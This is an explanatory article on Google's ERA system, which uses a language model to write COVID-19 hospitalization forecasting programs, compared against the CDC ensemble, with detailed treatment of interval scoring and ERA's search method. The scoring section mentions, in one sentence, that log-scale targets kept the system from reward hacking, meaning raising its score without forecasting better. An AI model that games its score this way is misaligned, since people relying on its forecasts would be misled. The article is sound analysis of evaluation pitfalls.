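# Google's ERA system and the CDC ensemble in forecasting COVID-19 hospitalizations

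## The forecasting task, the CDC ensemble and Google's claim

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. Its main forecast is an ensemble, which combines forecasts that separate teams submit each week. In September 2025, researchers at Google reported that an AI system had written forecasting programs that beat this ensemble. The system, which Google calls Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), uses a large language model to rewrite a program repeatedly to improve its score. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) tested ERA on six scientific problems, including COVID-19 forecasting. They reported an average error of 26 for ERA in the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble.

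The result drew attention because the ensemble already pools the work of many specialists. Aygün and colleagues describe a field of dozens of expert-led teams from universities, companies and government, and call the ensemble the gold standard of epidemiological prediction in the United States. A University of Virginia author who has built models for COVID-19 and influenza highlighted the paper in a post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), because so much of the work in this area goes into testing ideas, comparing methods and debugging.

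Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, say the problem appeals to AI developers because the prediction task is easy to understand, success is measured numerically and there is a public leaderboard. They also dispute Google's result for 2024–25, arguing that ERA's models used figures that included hospitals' later corrections.

### What the teams forecast

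A forecast hub is a public project that collects forecasts of the same quantity from many teams each week, in one format. The Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst hosted the COVID-19 Forecast Hub for its first four years, starting in April 2020. The hub paused in the summer of 2024. The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics restarted it late that fall, according to NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a session from a course on outbreak forecasting. The season in Google's comparison was therefore the first that the CDC ran itself, and some earlier rules no longer applied.

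The target was the weekly number of patients newly admitted to hospital with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 in each of 52 jurisdictions (the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). Teams could also forecast the national total, but Google's comparison leaves it out. CDC explains in *Behind the Model* that it chose admissions because hospitals report them widely, they are common enough to forecast (deaths are rarer), and a hospital that expects a surge can add staff or postpone elective surgery.

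The figures come from the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), the CDC system through which hospitals report. According to *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, CDC's guide for participants, a preliminary version of each week's data comes out on Wednesday and the official version on Friday. Hospitals can still revise a figure after that.

Teams have until 11 p.m. Eastern Time on Wednesday to submit. The Saturday after the deadline is the reference date, which labels the round, and the horizon counts weeks from there:

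last day of the forecast week = reference date + 7 × horizon (in days)

In the round with reference date February 15, 2025, horizon 0 is the week that ended on that Saturday, and horizon 3 is the week that ended on March 8. Horizon 0 still has to be forecast, because at the Wednesday deadline the week has three days left and the newest data run only through the previous Saturday. The hub also accepts estimates for horizon −1, the week just past. Google's comparison uses horizons 0 to 3.

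For each of those weeks, in each jurisdiction, a team submits 23 quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. The probabilities go from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 to describe unlikely outcomes. A full set for 52 jurisdictions and four horizons comes to 4,784 numbers a week.

Three of the 23 are enough to show the idea. The values below come from CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* and are for national admissions in the week ending October 24, 2026. They are in the format the hub used in 2024–25.

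| Quantile level | Forecast admissions | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2,500 | 2.5% chance of a lower figure |
| 0.5 (median) | 3,600 | Equal chance of a lower or a higher figure |
| 0.975 | 5,800 | 2.5% chance of a higher figure |

Hospitals had so far reported 3,800 admissions for the week ending October 10, so the median forecast was a slight fall. The outer two values form a 95% prediction interval, which here extends well above that count. A narrow interval is more useful to a hospital planner than a wide one, provided that outcomes fall inside such intervals at about the stated rate. The weighted interval score (WIS), the error measure used for every comparison in Google's paper, accounts for both the width of the interval and whether the outcome falls inside it. Lower scores are better.

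### How the hub combines the forecasts

The method for building the ensemble has changed several times, and descriptions of the older versions are still online. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which ran from 2020 to 2024, first averaged the teams' predicted values, then switched to the median in late July 2020. From November 2021, its death forecasts used a weighted median of the ten models with the best record over the previous 12 weeks. Its official hospitalization forecasts continued to use an unweighted median of all eligible models.

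The 2024–25 ensemble was also an unweighted median. For each jurisdiction, horizon and quantile level, the hub ordered the submitted values and took the middle one, giving every model equal weight regardless of its past accuracy.

Suppose five models give median forecasts of 90, 100, 110, 130 and 400 admissions for a state. The ensemble takes the median of these, which is 110. The average would be 166, higher than four of the five forecasts, because of one model that may have broken down that week. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray (2022) concluded that an equally weighted median is a good choice for public health use, and that weights can help where some teams have a stable record of good forecasts. The median does not correct a mistake that most of the models share. The CDC warns that if all the models rely on data that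 omit part of the population, the ensemble will have the same bias.

The NFIDD data for the hub Google compared itself with contain 19 models for the rounds from November 23, 2024 to July 12, 2025. Two are the hub's own, the ensemble and the baseline. The other 17 came from about a dozen teams and include a live entry from Google that took part in 12 rounds. Few of them submitted every week, and an average round had around 12 outside models, some of which covered only certain places or horizons. The ensemble still combined a broad mix of methods, but it was much smaller than at the height of the pandemic, and "dozens of teams" describes the earlier hub better.

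### The baseline and the competing models

The baseline model provides a minimum standard for judging whether a forecast is useful. Its median forecast for every future week is the most recent observed value. If a state last reported 120 admissions, the median is 120 for all four horizons, with a spread based on how the series has behaved in the past. The baseline does well when admissions are flat and badly when they rise or fall quickly. Many models fail to beat it over a season. Of the nine outside models that submitted at least 60% of the possible forecasts in 2024–25, five did better than the baseline and four did worse.

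The outside models make different assumptions about an epidemic. Four kinds matter most for Google's paper because ERA later received descriptions of such models as starting points.

- Autoregressive models predict the next value from a weighted sum of recent ones. The University of Massachusetts entry UMass-ar6_pooled uses the last six weeks, takes the fourth root of the admissions first so that large states do not swamp small ones, and applies the same weights in every jurisdiction.
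- Gradient boosting models, such as UMass-gbqr, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left over.
- Renewal-equation models, such as CEPH-Rtrend_covid, treat new infections as the product of recent infections and a reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. They estimate that number from the hospital data and project it forward.
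- Climatological models go by the calendar. CMU-climate_baseline, from Carnegie Mellon University, looks up what happened around the same weeks in past years, from 2022 on, and forms its quantiles from those values.

Others simulate the spread of the virus directly. MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, for example, divides the country into subpopulations and moves people between them along a mobility network. In 2024–25 it scored worse than the flat baseline, while the simple autoregressive model scored best of the regular outside entries. The climatological model came last by a wide margin, which the NFIDD course attributes to COVID-19 not being very seasonal yet.

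Teams also change their models during a season. Delphi (2025), the Carnegie Mellon forecasting group, started the season on November 21, 2024 with a plain average of two climatological models and a linear one, and replaced that average six days later. A team's score for a whole season can therefore cover several versions of its method, including early ones it abandoned.

### How hard the ensemble is to beat

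The best-known evidence for the ensemble is Cramer, Ray and colleagues' (2022) *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, which compared forecasts of reported US deaths over the first year and a half of the pandemic. Accuracy varied a great deal between individual models and over time. The ensemble was more consistent, and over the whole period it was more accurate than every model that had contributed to it. In 2020, only about half of 23 regularly submitted death models did better than the flat baseline, a naive forecast.

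However, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) put the ensemble's advantage over the best single model during the pandemic at only 1%. In FluSight, the CDC's sister project for influenza, single models have outperformed the ensemble. Mathis and colleagues (2024) ranked the flu ensemble second in the 2021–22 season and fifth in 2022–23. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* places it among the top forecasts every year.

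The ensemble's strength is its consistency. One or two models may well beat it in most seasons, but a health department has to choose a forecast in November, before anyone knows which models those will be. Beating the ensemble for one season is creditable but not new, since four flu models did it in 2022–23.

If Google's figure is right, ERA beat the ensemble by about as much as the ensemble beat the best regular entry from an outside team. In the NFIDD scoring of 2024–25, the ensemble came first among the models with a reasonably full record. Its average WIS across the 52 jurisdictions was 25.6, about 11% lower than the 29.0 of the runner-up, UMass-ar6_pooled. Two models with much shorter records, from the University of Georgia and the CDC's own forecasting center, did better than the ensemble on a measure that adjusts for which forecasts each model made. Google also reports an 11% improvement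 over the ensemble, and Bracher and Funk give the unrounded scores as 25.9 for ERA and 29.1 for the ensemble. The ensemble's score differs between the two calculations because they cover somewhat different weeks.

### Publication and the two claims

The paper first appeared as a preprint in September 2025, and Google Research announced it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software*. *Nature* published a revised version on May 19, 2026, the same day Google presented its science tools at I/O, its yearly developer conference. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, used the occasion to announce wider access to Computational Discovery, an experimental product that Google built with ERA and a second code-writing system, AlphaEvolve.

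*Nature* has released the referees' reports. Because the paper covers six fields, much of the review dealt with the search method, the missing code and the paper's broader claims about science. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee lists public health among the areas outside the reviewers' expertise, and another says they have no knowledge of the specific applications. A third discussed the COVID-19 experiments and asked to see the predicted curves, because a low, flat forecast with a narrow spread can score very well in some phases of the epidemic. The revised paper includes such plots.

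The paper makes two claims about COVID-19 that need separate evidence. The first covers the whole 2024–25 season. Google reran ERA for successive periods of the season, each time letting it choose a model using the preceding six weeks, and combined the forecasts into one record called Google Retrospective. This record had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble. The re-analysis by Bracher and Funk covers 1,430 combinations of jurisdiction and reference date from it.

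The second claim is that ERA produced fourteen models that each beat the CDC ensemble. Most are hybrids of two existing methods. The test for this claim covers only three reference dates, April 5, 12 and 19, 2025, or 156 combinations of jurisdiction and date. The abstract of the *Nature* version mentions only this claim and omits the length of the test.

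## Scoring a forecast that gives probabilities

Each forecast gives 23 numbers for a week's hospital count, so comparing forecasters requires a rule that turns those numbers and the actual count into a single measure of error. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater data in disease forecasting, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in epidemiology. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) set out the version for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Both sides of the dispute over ERA use this score. Johannes Bracher later co-wrote the re-analysis of Google's result, and Nicholas Reich, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, worked on Google's follow-up study in 2026.

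### The interval score

Quantiles come in pairs. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, for example, are the two ends of a 90% interval. Call the lower end l, the upper end u and the outcome y. The symbol α stands for the probability that the forecast leaves outside the interval, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y misses the interval)

If y lies inside the interval, only the interval's width counts toward the score. If y lies outside, the penalty is larger for intervals with a higher stated probability. Each admission between y and the nearest end of the interval adds 4 points for a 50% interval, 20 for a 90% interval, and 100 for a 98% interval.

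Because of those multipliers, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Take the upper end of a 90% interval. Raising it by one admission always adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome is higher still. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 20. The best upper end has exactly 5% of the probability above it, which makes it the 0.95 quantile that the hub asked for. The same argument holds at the lower end, and for any α the best interval leaves α/2 of the probability beyond each end.

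Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by submitting anything other than their real beliefs. In a single week, an overconfident forecast can still easily beat an honest one by luck. Until its 2018/19 season, the CDC's influenza challenge used a score that gave credit for probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. Bracher and colleagues note that this made the results easier to explain to practitioners but made the score improper.

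### From one interval to eleven

The WIS combines the interval scores with the error of the median, m. For K intervals,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K] ÷ (K + ½)

where IS₁ is the interval score of the first interval, and so on. The hub's 23 quantiles give one median and 11 intervals, so K = 11 and the divisor is 11.5. The intervals run from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, plus 95% and 98%.

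Multiplying an interval score by α/2 cancels the 2/α in front of the miss. In the weighted sum, each admission by which the actual count falls outside an interval therefore adds 1 point at every level, and only the penalty for width varies. That penalty is a quarter of the width for a 50% interval, a twentieth for a 90% interval and a hundredth for a 98% interval.

With these weights, the WIS closely approximates the continuous ranked probability score, an older measure that needs the full probability distribution. The WIS is also in the same unit as the forecast, here hospital admissions. If a forecaster gives the same value for all 23 quantiles, the WIS is the distance between that value and the outcome. ERA's average WIS of 26 therefore equals the score of single-number forecasts that miss by 26 admissions on average.

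### A worked example

Two forecasts for the same state and week show how the terms work. Both have a median of 100. Forecast A is narrower, with a 50% interval of 90–115 and a 90% interval of 70–150. Forecast B has a 50% interval of 80–125 and a 90% interval of 50–190. Each forecast has only two intervals, so K = 2 and the divisor is 2.5.

| Term | A, if 130 admitted | B, if 130 admitted | A, if 102 admitted | B, if 102 admitted |
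|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median: ½ × distance | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% interval: ¼ × width | 6.25 | 11.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| 50% interval: miss | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% interval: 1/20 × width | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 90% interval: miss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 40.25 | 38.25 | 11.25 | 19.25 |
| **WIS** (sum ÷ 2.5) | **16.1** | **15.3** | **4.5** | **7.7** |

At 130 admissions, both 50% intervals are too low, A's by 15 and B's by 5. B scores slightly better because its smaller miss outweighs the penalty for its greater width. At 102, neither forecast misses, and A scores clearly better because it is more precise.

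A is 3.2 points better than B when the outcome is 102 and only 0.8 points worse when it is 130. If those were the only two possible outcomes, B would be the better forecast only if 130 occurred more than 80% of the time. B's wider intervals help more when the outcome is higher. At 190 admissions, A scores 68.1 and B scores 51.3, because the top of A's 90% interval is 40 admissions too low, while B's interval just contains the outcome. A model with narrow intervals can therefore build up a lead during a quiet stretch of the season that it would lose in a sudden surge. A comparison that doesn't include a surge cannot show whether the narrow intervals were justified.

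Two models with the same WIS can have quite different faults, so it helps to separate the penalty for width from the penalty for misses. For the outcome of 130, A's score of 16.1 is 4.1 for width plus 12 for misses, and B's 15.3 is 7.3 for width plus 8 for misses. Splitting the misses further into forecasts that were too high and too low shows whether a model has a consistent bias.

### How far a bad miss counts

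The WIS depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues show the difference with two forecasts of a count such as hospital beds needed. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190, far above both. The forecast of 60 gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread makes 190 slightly more probable. The forecast of 80 gets the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*).

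For a hospital, the WIS ranking seems more useful. A planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the forecast of 80 and 118 with the other. Both are much too few, but 128 is closer to the number needed. The logarithmic score also becomes infinitely bad if a forecast gives the outcome zero probability, and it cannot be calculated from quantiles alone. According to the paper, it may still be more suitable where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences. Under the WIS, each further admission in an extreme miss adds only about one point, which limits the penalty for an overconfident model.

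### Averaging over states and weeks

Google's comparison uses several thousand scores, one for each jurisdiction, reference date and horizon. A plain mean is the natural way to combine them, and it keeps the score proper. But each score is measured in admissions, so the places and weeks with the most admissions affect the mean most.

In an invented example, a large state has 20 million residents and 1,000 admissions in the week, and a small state has 500,000 residents and 20 admissions. Models C and D each forecast a single number per state, so their WIS is the absolute error.

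| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the large state (outcome 1,000) | 1,080 | 1,090 |
| Forecast for the small state (outcome 20) | 32 | 23 |
| Mean error in admissions | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Mean error per 100,000 residents | 1.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean error on the log scale | 0.26 | 0.11 |

C scores better than D when errors are measured in admissions. C's forecast for the small state is 60% too high and D's is only 15% too high, but that gap affects the score less than a difference of one percentage point in the large state. D scores far better on either of the other scales.

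Peak weeks have the same effect. Bracher and Funk found that in Google's comparison, nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and reference date account for 20% of ERA's advantage over the ensemble. The December 28, 2024 round, one of about 28, accounts for 28%. Errors in a few such cases can therefore change the average considerably.

Distant horizons can also dominate an average score, since errors tend to grow with time, and Bracher and colleagues suggest looking at each horizon separately. They add that there is no generally accepted way to test whether a difference between two average scores could be due to chance. The usual test, Diebold-Mariano, has no agreed extension for forecasts of several places at once. States often go through the same wave together, so 52 of them provide much less evidence than 52 independent trials.

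There is still a good case for measuring error in admissions. A shortage of 100 beds is a bigger problem than a shortage of three, and a health department may well want a score that gives the most weight to the places and weeks where most people are ill. But because the mean WIS measures how many admissions a forecast was off by, it is a poor guide to how well a model would work for a state with few admissions, such as Wyoming.

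### The log scale and the per-person scale

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend calculating a second WIS from the logarithms of the outcome and of every quantile. This score roughly measures relative error, so a forecast that is 10% too high adds about as much to the score in a state with 1,000 admissions as in one with 100.

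Their other argument for the log scale is based on how epidemics grow. Suppose a state has 100 admissions, and the number doubles to 200 in three weeks. One model predicts half the true growth rate, which gives 141 admissions, and another predicts one and a half times the true rate, which gives 283. Both misjudge the growth rate by the same amount, but the low forecast is off by 59 admissions and the high one by 83. On the log scale, both errors are 0.35. A plain WIS therefore penalizes underestimating growth less than overestimating it. It also gives little weight to missing the start of a wave, when the numbers are still small, although an early warning may be the most useful thing a forecast can provide.

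The choice of scale affects results. Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 hub, using forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. Changing the scale usually left the models in much the same order for any single forecast, but it considerably changed their relative scores when averaged over countries and weeks. The hub's ensemble came first on both scales.

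Zero has no logarithm, so the usual solution is to add 1 to every value first. Adding a much smaller number gives the smallest places too much influence. Adding 0.001 to the European data gave those places the largest weight. The logarithm also has to be taken of the forecasts and outcomes, before the WIS is calculated. Taking the logarithm of the WIS itself produces an improper score, and overconfident models did best under it in a simulation.

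The log scale is also useful when a program is searching for a better score. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that log-scale targets kept Google's system from reward hacking, which means improving the score without doing the task better.

Dividing by population is simpler. A per-person WIS shows how large the error is relative to the community, and it stays proper because the population is known in advance. Dividing by the outcome generally makes the score improper, because the outcome is unknown when the forecast is due. But peak weeks still dominate a per-person score, and chance affects small states more. One unexpected admission adds 0.2 per 100,000 in a state of 500,000 people and 0.005 in a state of 20 million.

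### Relative WIS and missing forecasts

A mean WIS of 26 is hard to interpret on its own, since the same model would have a much lower score in a mild season. Relative WIS compares two models on the same weeks. In its simplest form, it is one model's mean WIS divided by the other's. Bracher and Funk get 0.89 for ERA against the ensemble, an 11% improvement. Large states and peak weeks dominate this ratio as much as they dominate mean WIS, because both means are measured in admissions.

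The simple ratio is unreliable when teams skip weeks. In a season with one peak week and one quiet week, the ensemble might score 60 and 10, a second model might score 66 and 12, and a third might forecast only the quiet week and score 11. The third model's mean of 11 looks far better than the ensemble's 35, though it did worse than the ensemble in the only week they both forecast.

The CDC's adjustment deals with this by comparing models in pairs. As *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, a study of forecasts for England, sets out the calculation, it has two steps:

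1. For each pair of models, take only the forecasts that both made, and divide one mean WIS by the other.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of all its ratios, including the ratio of 1 with itself. (The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product.)

In the example, the ensemble gets 0.93, the part-time model 1.00 and the second model 1.07, which is a sensible order. Hubs often divide these figures by the baseline model's, so that a result of 1 is as good as the baseline. Two models with short records did better than the ensemble on this kind of measure in 2024–25.

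The adjustment allows a fair comparison between teams that submitted different sets of forecasts, but it doesn't estimate how a team would have done in the weeks it missed. A model's adjusted score also depends on which other models are in the pool. Dividing by another model's score technically makes the result improper, though Bosse and colleagues describe the practice as established and largely unproblematic.

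### Coverage

Forecasters also check whether the stated probabilities were right by measuring interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside an interval. A well-calibrated model's 50% intervals contain about half of the outcomes, and its 95% intervals contain about 95%. Lower coverage means that the model was overconfident, and higher coverage means that its intervals were wider than necessary. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the 50% intervals for daily COVID-19 cases contained 60.9% of the data points and the 95% intervals contained 99.5%, so the intervals were somewhat too wide.

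A model can have a low WIS and poor coverage. Suppose a model always gives a single number, with no spread, and is always off by 10 admissions. Its WIS is 10 and its coverage is zero. A perfectly calibrated model with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 50 has an expected WIS of about 28. The overconfident model scores better because its forecasts are much closer to actual admissions. Intervals wide enough to reflect its errors would improve its score further, but a reader can't tell that from the score alone.

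Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead forecasts for the 2016/17 influenza season from two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, whose intervals were about equally wide. KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. But its 80% intervals contained every outcome, while SARIMA's contained 88%, which is closer to 80%.

A model can have good coverage even if its intervals are too wide to be useful, or if they are too narrow at the peak and too wide for the rest of the season. Coverage and the WIS therefore work best together, with the WIS measuring overall quality and coverage serving as a check on the probabilities.

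### What the *Nature* paper reports

Aygün and colleagues report the mean WIS, in admissions, for the whole season, by week and by jurisdiction. They do not report coverage or log-scale, per-person or pairwise relative scores. The season comparison includes only teams that submitted at least 75% of the forecasts, to limit the effect of missing ones.

The results by jurisdiction partly make up for the lack of scores on other scales. ERA had lower error than the CDC ensemble in most jurisdictions, so its lead does not come only from a few large states. But counting the jurisdictions where ERA did better does not show how large the differences were in relative terms or reduce the influence of peak weeks.

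The evidence on calibration consists of plots. According to one caption, plots for five jurisdictions show that ERA's prediction intervals are better calibrated. According to another, the intervals of ERA's models were much narrower than the ensemble's and consistently contained the outcome. That plot covers four jurisdictions and three reference dates in April 2025, or 24 different outcomes. Even if the intervals contained all 24, that would be too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 90% with any confidence. In the *Peer Review File*, the referee who had asked for the plots calls the narrower bands in them the clearest advantage of ERA's models, and says that they "usually" contain the true values.

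None of the referees asked for coverage figures in their published reports. These figures would have been easy to add, and they matter here because narrow intervals score well in a calm period like April 2025. Google has since released the forecasts behind the season comparison, so other researchers can calculate the missing measures.

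## How ERA writes a forecasting model

ERA searches for the forecasting program with the lowest WIS. A language model writes a program in Python, separate code tests it on past weeks, and the language model then rewrites that program or an earlier one. After a set number of rounds, ERA returns the program with the best score. This program is ordinary code and can make forecasts without the language model.

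The user has to supply the score. The weighted interval score (WIS) already existed, but Aygün and colleagues write that inventing a suitable score for open-ended scientific problems takes expertise and creativity.

### One cycle

Each cycle starts with a prompt that gives the language model a description of the task, the score to improve, information about the data, and the code and score of an existing program, called the parent. In its COVID-19 prompt, Google asks for Python code for a "competition". The prompt can also include a short description of a forecasting method. Google later used such descriptions to pass on ideas from other teams' models.

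The language model has to write one function that takes past data with known outcomes, plus the cases to forecast, and returns the forecasts. The prompt includes a minimal version that always predicts the average of the past outcomes. This is simpler than even the hub's flat baseline, so the first few rewrites have plenty of room for improvement.

The prompt includes an instruction not to test the forecasts inside the function, because Google's code does that. But the language model can attach a list of settings to try, such as different numbers of past weeks. Google's code then scores each setting and returns a summary.

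The new program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. The testing code compares the program's forecasts with the admissions that followed and calculates the average WIS over a validation period of six weekly rounds. ERA stores the program and its score as a node in a tree, branching from its parent program. Later prompts can use the score and the output of the run.

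Many of the programs ERA writes fail. In the published search tree for another of Google's tasks, labeling satellite images, 9 of the first 20 rewrites scored minus infinity, presumably because they crashed or returned nothing usable. These failures do little harm because ERA ranks them last and continues with other programs.

Google Research's public code repository, *ERA*, reduces the cycle to two functions that a user must provide. One generates a new program from an old one, usually by prompting a language model, and the other runs and scores it. The repository also has example notebooks for two scientific tasks. According to the *Peer Review File*, one referee found an earlier version of the code sufficient for applying the algorithm to new problems, while another called it inadequate because it lacked the prompts, the scoring code and the settings behind the published results.

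### Choosing the next program to rewrite

Always rewriting the best program would be simple, but that program may have little potential left, while a slightly worse one could be a few edits away from a large improvement. ERA therefore gives every program in the tree a priority and rewrites the one with the highest:

priority = rank score + c × (1/|T|) × √N / (1 + V)

Here |T| is the number of programs in the tree, V is the number of visits to this program, N is the total number of visits to all programs, and c is a constant that Aygün and colleagues set to 1.

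The rank score depends on how the program compares with the others:

rank score = (rank − 1) / (|T| − 1)

The worst program has rank 1 and the best has rank |T|, so the rank score runs from 0 to 1. Because ERA uses ranks, the same value of c can work for a WIS of 26 and for an accuracy of 0.7. The rank score also does not depend on the size of an improvement, so a program that beats the previous best by 0.1 gets the same score as one that beats it by 10.

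A program's visit count starts at 1 and goes up by 1 whenever ERA adds a descendant, whether a direct rewrite or a rewrite of a rewrite. The last part of the formula is a bonus for programs with few descendants. A larger c would increase this bonus, so ERA would spend more time on those programs.

Google chose c on a set of 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. According to the reply to the referees, several authors spent six months improving the system on Kaggle competitions, then used the same configuration for the scientific problems. The search method was therefore not tuned to the COVID-19 season on which Google tested it, although the forecasting programs were.

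### Two steps of the search

Suppose a tree has three programs. A is the starting program, B is a rewrite of A, and C is a rewrite of B. A has two descendants and so three visits, B has two visits and C has one. The visits total 6, and each program's bonus is √6/3, or 0.816, divided by one more than its number of visits.

| Program | WIS | Rank score | Visits | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
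| A | 40 | 0 | 3 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| B | 32 | 1 | 2 | 0.272 | **1.272** |
| C | 34 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.908 |

ERA rewrites B. Suppose the new program, D, has a WIS of 37, worse than its parent's. D starts with one visit, and A and B each gain one, bringing the total to 9 visits. The bonus is now √9/4, or 0.75, divided as before.

| Program | WIS | Rank score | Visits | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
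| A | 40 | 0 | 4 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| B | 32 | 1 | 3 | 0.188 | **1.188** |
| C | 34 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.375 | 1.042 |
| D | 37 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.708 |

ERA rewrites B again, but B's lead over C has fallen from 0.36 to 0.15. If the next two rewrites of B also score worse than C, C's priority reaches 1.123 and B's drops to 1.108. ERA then rewrites C for the first time.

### Returning to an abandoned branch

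One place in the ranking changes a program's priority a lot in a small tree, but by only 0.002 in a tree of 500 programs, so visits matter much more in the larger tree. A program with no descendants can overtake a leader that has a great many if it ranks within about √N/2 places of the leader. If the 500 programs have 15 ancestors each on average, N is 8,000 and the limit is about 45 places.

ERA always builds on a new best program next, because that program has the highest rank and the fewest possible visits. It returns to other branches when the best program has produced many descendants and none of them is better.

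This helps because progress is uneven. The supplement shows a search for a program that solves difficult integrals, where a score closer to zero is better. Program 361 scored −2.10. More than 250 programs later, the best score had risen only to −2.07. Program 687 then reached −0.88 by using a standard integration routine more persistently and applying a better rule for when to stop. Someone watching only recent scores would probably have ended the search before that.

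### How it differs from AlphaZero

ERA adapts its selection rule from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for playing board games. Each position in these games has a limited number of legal moves. AlphaZero starts at the current position and works down the tree, choosing a move at each level until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.

The language model can rewrite a program in endless ways, whereas a position in a board game has a fixed list of legal moves. Even the same prompt produces different code each time. ERA therefore compares all the programs directly, wherever they are in the tree, and can rewrite any of them again. Aygün and colleagues say this makes the method closer to an older algorithm called Flat UCB than to AlphaZero.

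AlphaZero's formula also includes a neural network's estimate of how promising each move is. ERA replaces this estimate with 1/|T|, which is the same for every program, so the choice of parent depends only on ranks and visits. If a program contains an excellent idea but a bug ruins its score, it ranks low despite the idea. ERA then returns to it only if its bonus becomes large enough, which may never happen for a program near the bottom of a large tree.

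ERA keeps every program it writes, which takes little storage when a run produces a few thousand short programs. Many other search methods discard programs as they go. Beam search keeps only a few candidates at each stage, and some evolutionary methods keep only the latest generation.

### Settings and cost for COVID-19

For COVID-19, each run of ERA used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap Google model, to write 2,000 programs. ERA's developers told the referees that the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave slightly better results, but not enough to justify the cost. They also found that scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs, so 2,000 left some margin.

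The programs could use only past hospital admissions and the population of each state. They had no direct information about wastewater, vaccination or new variants. Population data let a program convert admissions into rates and learn from large and small states together.

Google replaced missing values with zeros. This keeps programs from crashing, but makes a missing report look like a week with no admissions. If a state's figures read 200, 0 and 210, a simple model may treat the zero as a real collapse in admissions, followed by a surge. A rewritten program that ignores implausible zeros could score considerably better without any new idea about epidemics.

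The supplement gives the average cost of one program. The language model read 9,607 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 3,392, and the program took 1.2 minutes to run on an ordinary processor. The totals for longer searches follow by multiplication:

| | One program | One run (2,000 programs) | 14 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 9,607 | 19.2 million | 269 million |
| Tokens written | 3,392 | 6.8 million | 95 million |
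| Processor time | 1.2 minutes | 40 hours | 560 hours |

The last column is an estimate for the whole 2024–25 season, which Google divided into 14 periods with a separate search for each. It assumes 2,000 programs per search and leaves out repeat runs.

The COVID-19 programs ran faster than those for the other five tasks. On Google's neuroscience task, predicting activity in a zebrafish brain, a single program took more than three hours on a graphics processor. Because the COVID-19 programs run quickly, ERA can test thousands of forecasting ideas, far more than a team of epidemiologists could code by hand in a season. Testing so many also makes ERA more likely to find a program that happens to suit the six validation weeks.

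### A generated forecasting program

The programs that ERA wrote for COVID-19 mostly use familiar forecasting techniques. One of them combines two models from the hub, the autoregressive UMass-ar6_pooled and the climatological CMU-climate_baseline. Google's experts read the code and described it as a "seasonally-aware method for estimating uncertainty" that uses the past errors of an autoregressive model. In outline, such a program works like this:

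1. It predicts admissions from the figures for recent weeks.
2. It makes the same kind of prediction for past weeks and records how far each one was from the actual figure.
3. It uses the spread of those errors to set the quantiles, taking the time of year into account.

Suppose the model predicts 100 admissions for a week in January. If 5% of comparable winter outcomes were at least 20 below the prediction and 5% were at least 60 above it, the 90% interval is 80 to 160. For a week in April, when past errors were smaller, the same prediction might have an interval of 88 to 115.

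The UMass model, as Google described it to ERA, uses one variance for each state year-round. Letting the spread vary with the time of year can lower the WIS even if the median forecasts stay the same, because the intervals can be narrow in quiet months and wide in winter. But COVID-19 is not yet very seasonal, so the program could be overconfident if a wave arrived in spring.

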